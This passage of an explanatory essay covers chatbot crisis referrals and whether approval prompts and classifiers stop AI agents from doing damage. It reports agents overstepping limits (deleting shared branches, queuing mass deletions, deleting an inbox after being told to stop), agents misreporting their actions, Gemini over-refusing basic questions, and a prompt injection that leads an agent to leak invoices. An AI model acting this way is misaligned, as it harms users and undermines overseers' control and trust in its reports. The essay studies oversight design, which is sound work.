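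The law mostly covers the first referral. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a summary on an app company's website, counts two state laws that require a crisis protocol. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user declines. All 17 chatbots in their test made the first referral, so a rule that requires only this would not distinguish the best from the worst.

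### Who else finds out?

Developers can also contact someone themselves, so help doesn't depend on the user making a call. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review conversations that its software flags for possible violence, and the company notifies the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others. In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may instead alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's.

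Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that in February 2026 Meta also announced Instagram alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search for suicide-related terms.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a procedure for adult users that began in May. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, and if they agree that it is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice.

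The human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour, which may be too long for someone about to harm himself, and until then he has only the chatbot's advice. The notice also leaves out what he wrote, which protects his privacy, but the contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and has to find out the rest from him.

The procedure does nothing for users who haven't set it up. NPR (2026) found in September that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user. When she asked about it, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

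Choosing a contact in advance may most help people who already accept help. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that members of her peer support groups had wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, warned that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others. Someone who feels that way may never name a contact.

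### False alarms and lost trust

How readily a chatbot should raise an alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. As with hospital monitors, most alarms for a rare danger are likely to be false. Suppose a chatbot flags 1,085 conversations that mention suicide, and 95 are emergencies. Showing a hotline number to all 1,085 users would do little harm. Sending police to all of them would frighten hundreds of people who were in no immediate danger and take officers away from other emergencies.

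A sensible escalation rule has several thresholds. The software could offer a helpline number at the slightest sign of danger, ask a human reviewer whether to contact a friend when the risk looks serious, and involve emergency services only when someone seems about to act.

Even a response that is easy to give has a drawback if it replaces a useful answer. The Independent's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* describes a 2025 test by the research organisation RAND in which Gemini often declined to answer even basic questions about suicide statistics. One of the researchers thought Google might have gone too far.

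Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. The SF Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out* (2025) notes that AI appeals to people with mental health problems partly because it won't send the police to their homes. How much this matters depends on how well the alerts work. For example, if talking to a chatbot protected 5% of users in danger and compulsory alerts would protect another 10%, the alerts would do more good than harm as long as fewer than two-thirds of those users stopped confiding. If the alerts would protect only another 1%, they would do more harm than good once more than a sixth stopped.

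Both figures are invented because the real ones are unknown. Making the contact optional avoids much of the problem, since users who object needn't name one, but it leaves out users in danger who haven't signed up.

### Is anyone there to answer?

Even if a user calls a crisis line, someone has to answer and the call has to help. There is some evidence that crisis lines help. In a 2007 study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US crisis centres. Callers were less suicidal by the end of the call, and their hopelessness continued to ease over the following weeks.

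However, only 380 of the callers took part in the follow-up, and there was no comparison group. People tend to call when they feel at their worst, so some would have felt better even if they hadn't called. The study also can't show whether people who call because a chatbot suggested it benefit as much as those who decide to call on their own.

The capacity of human support lines is a more immediate worry. The SF Standard reported in August 2025 that a California support line was about to lose 80% of its state funding and planned to lay off 200 of its 250 staff. Its chief executive expected it to answer only about 6,000 of its 30,000 monthly calls. A teenager who relied on the line said its replies had already become slower and less personal. The teenager sometimes turned to ChatGPT instead.

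NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT led just 1% of them to call a crisis line, that would be over 10,000 calls a week. Those calls would be spread across many countries, but a disaster could drive up distress in one region and overload its counsellors. Developers that send people to crisis lines therefore have a reason to help pay for them, and to check that a line is answering before recommending it.

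None of these chatbot tests measured deaths or self-harm, or followed real users to see whether they reached a person. The tests can show that a chatbot failed to offer help, but not that offering help saves lives. Lockman told NPR that she wants research on Trusted Contact's impact before she believes it saves lives.

OpenAI could run a trial much like the hospital ones. It could invite a random half of consenting users to name a contact when they sign up, then compare how many people in each half later need hospital treatment for self-harm. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise need such treatment within a year, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Few hospitals could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT has enough users.

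## Do approval prompts stop AI agents from doing damage?

A software agent that misjudges a crisis can act on its mistake, rather than just giving bad advice as a chatbot would. Suppose the service that sends the flood town's evacuation texts crashes during a storm, and an engineer assigns an agent to repair it. The agent reads the error log, finds that the disk is full, and proposes deleting a folder of old files to make room. The town needs the service back quickly, but if the folder holds the only list of residents' phone numbers, deleting it would prolong the outage.

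Many agents escalate decisions to a person through a permission prompt. The agent proposes an action, a rule classes it as safe or risky, and the software holds a risky action until a person approves, edits or refuses it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks, in which the software blocks anything on a deny list, allows anything on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether anyone could undo it.

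| Proposed action | Can the town undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | There is nothing to undo | Very little | Allow |
| Restart the crashed service | Usually | A few more minutes of outage | Allow |
| Delete the folder | Only from a backup | Nobody gets a warning | Ask |
| Post the residents' list on a public site to get help | No | A permanent loss of privacy | Deny |

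If the engineer never refuses a good command, a prompt is worth its delay when

chance of harm × chance that she refuses a harmful command × size of the harm > harm from the delay.

Suppose a command has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and an engineer takes a minute to answer the approval prompt. During a storm, that delay does 2 units of harm. If she refuses half of all harmful commands, the prompt prevents 5 units on average, which is more than the delay causes. If she refuses only 14%, it prevents 1.4 units and does more harm than good. On a quiet afternoon, when a minute's delay does almost no harm, the prompt is worth having even at the 14% rate.

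### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93%. These approval rates, like override rates, don't show whether people are deciding well.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence that many prompts get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. For six of the seven types, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational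 harm reported more approvals without close review than other developers did.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Practitioners also listed time pressure as one factor in how closely they oversee an agent, which suggests that oversight may be weaker during an outage.

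People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the share of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

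That may be right, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five reasons listed.

People who review finished code show a similar drift toward approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects did not rise. However, the agents may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

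### Do reviewers catch the dangerous command?

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. As with hospital alarms, the lower rate could be due to fatigue or to a reasonable guess that the next prompt would be as harmless as the earlier ones.

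An automated classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People tended to miss the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only six of those 116, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and someone working on her own live system might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

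People respond better to approval prompts when they expect trouble and can see what a command will do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
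|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing that information around the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the short description, people refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. However, the two groups had different tasks and saw different proportions of unsafe requests, and refusing is routine when half of all requests are unsafe.

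The fullest prompts also take longer to answer. The consequence version added 17 seconds to a typical decision, or 28 minutes over 100 prompts but less than a minute and a half over five. During an outage, an engineer has time for prompts this detailed only if there are few of them.

Careful checking doesn't guarantee that people will catch an agent's mistakes either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although they found far more defects in some than in others.

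### What the prompt leaves out

Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared code server. In Anthropic's adapted account, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

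Nothing in that sequence looks suspicious, and someone who has just asked for a clean-up expects to see a delete command. A useful prompt would have shown that the branches were on the shared server and whether other people were using them.

Another mistake at Anthropic was much larger. An agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

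Sometimes the harm isn't visible in any single command. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoices into a file, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who hasn't traced where the file came from. Most of the 15 commercial systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request approval for single commands or calls.

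Users can't rely on the agent's own description of a command to fill the gap. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of them with confirmed harm. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. These figures show that an agent that has misunderstood a command will probably describe it wrongly too, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents mislead users in general, because people mostly report agents that have failed.

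An approval prompt should therefore draw on a separate record of what the agent has done. Anthropic likewise gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

### Asking only about risky actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier, the default for many Claude Code users. The software allows reading and ordinary edits within the project, and the classifier decides whether to allow other actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person to approve actions.

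In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded an agent's instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

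Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. Also, if the safety system flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, the percentage there would be lower even if the agents did just as much damage.

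A small experiment suggests that showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't by itself make them more alert to those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
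|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model passed on only the actions it found doubtful | 10 | 54% |
| The person set standing rules beforehand | 11 | 40% |

The model forwarded all seven excessive actions to people in the second group, who could have refused them. They refused no more than people who saw all 18 prompts, though a session of a few minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter. Some of the excessive actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were also harmless enough that people may have welcomed them.

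The standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

### When the agent asks by itself

An agent can also stop without a rule that forces it to. Anthropic found that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of these stops were to get approval for an action.

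Questions from the agent help when instructions are ambiguous and the agent knows that it is unsure. In the outage, it might ask whether the town still needs the old files. But it won't ask if it is wrongly confident that the phone list is rubbish. Deletions still need a fixed rule because an agent can miss its own mistakes, and the agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports mostly didn't notice the harm even after they had caused it.

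### Plans, limits and undo

The engineer could also approve the whole repair in advance, restrict what the agent can reach, make its actions reversible, or watch and interrupt.

| Safeguard | What it does best | Weakness in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Catches a harmful command that the engineer recognises | Slow, and easily becomes a habit |
| Approving a plan | Catches a wrong approach before work starts | The cause of the fault may turn out to be different |
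| Limiting access | Prevents damage that nobody notices in time | The repair may need more access |
| Making actions reversible | Lets the agent work fast and correct mistakes | A leaked file or sent message can't be recalled |
| Interrupting | Stops slow damage that someone is watching | Many commands finish too quickly |

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with plans. Many of the plan rejections probably express a preference for another approach, so they don't show that people spot more dangers in plans. Still, a plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and an engineer can approve it once. The software should require her approval again if the agent departs from the plan.

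Limits on access don't depend on anyone's attention. The repair agent could have full control of the crashed server but a read-only copy of the phone list. But the limits have to fit the job, or people remove them. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

An undo function reduces the need to predict what an agent will need. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed so it can reverse its own mistakes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with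 the usual safeguards (99%) and needed less input from the user.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would trigger about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. Those few actions still matter, because 40% of the reports of misused files with a known outcome involved permanent losses. The software must also identify irreversible actions in advance, and deleting a folder is reversible only if someone has backed it up.

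People can stop an agent only if they have enough time and a control that works. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow. A permission rule or stop control has to be part of the software that runs the agent's commands.

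### Is a prompt still worth having?

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiments mostly support it. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and repairing an emergency text service is such a change.

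The strongest argument for a prompt is that the person may have information the software lacks. The engineer may remember that a colleague moved the phone list into the old folder last week, and that one refusal would justify hundreds of needless approvals. A prompt also records who agreed to an action. The record helps an investigation, but it is a poor basis for blame if she had 16 seconds to decide and a misleading description of the action.

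During the repair, the agent could read logs and restart the service without approval, but it should ask the engineer before deleting anything. The prompt should list what is in the folder, when the town last backed it up and which programs still use it. If she doesn't answer within a minute, the agent could copy the files to another disk and check the copy before clearing the space. This would restore the service without losing the phone numbers.
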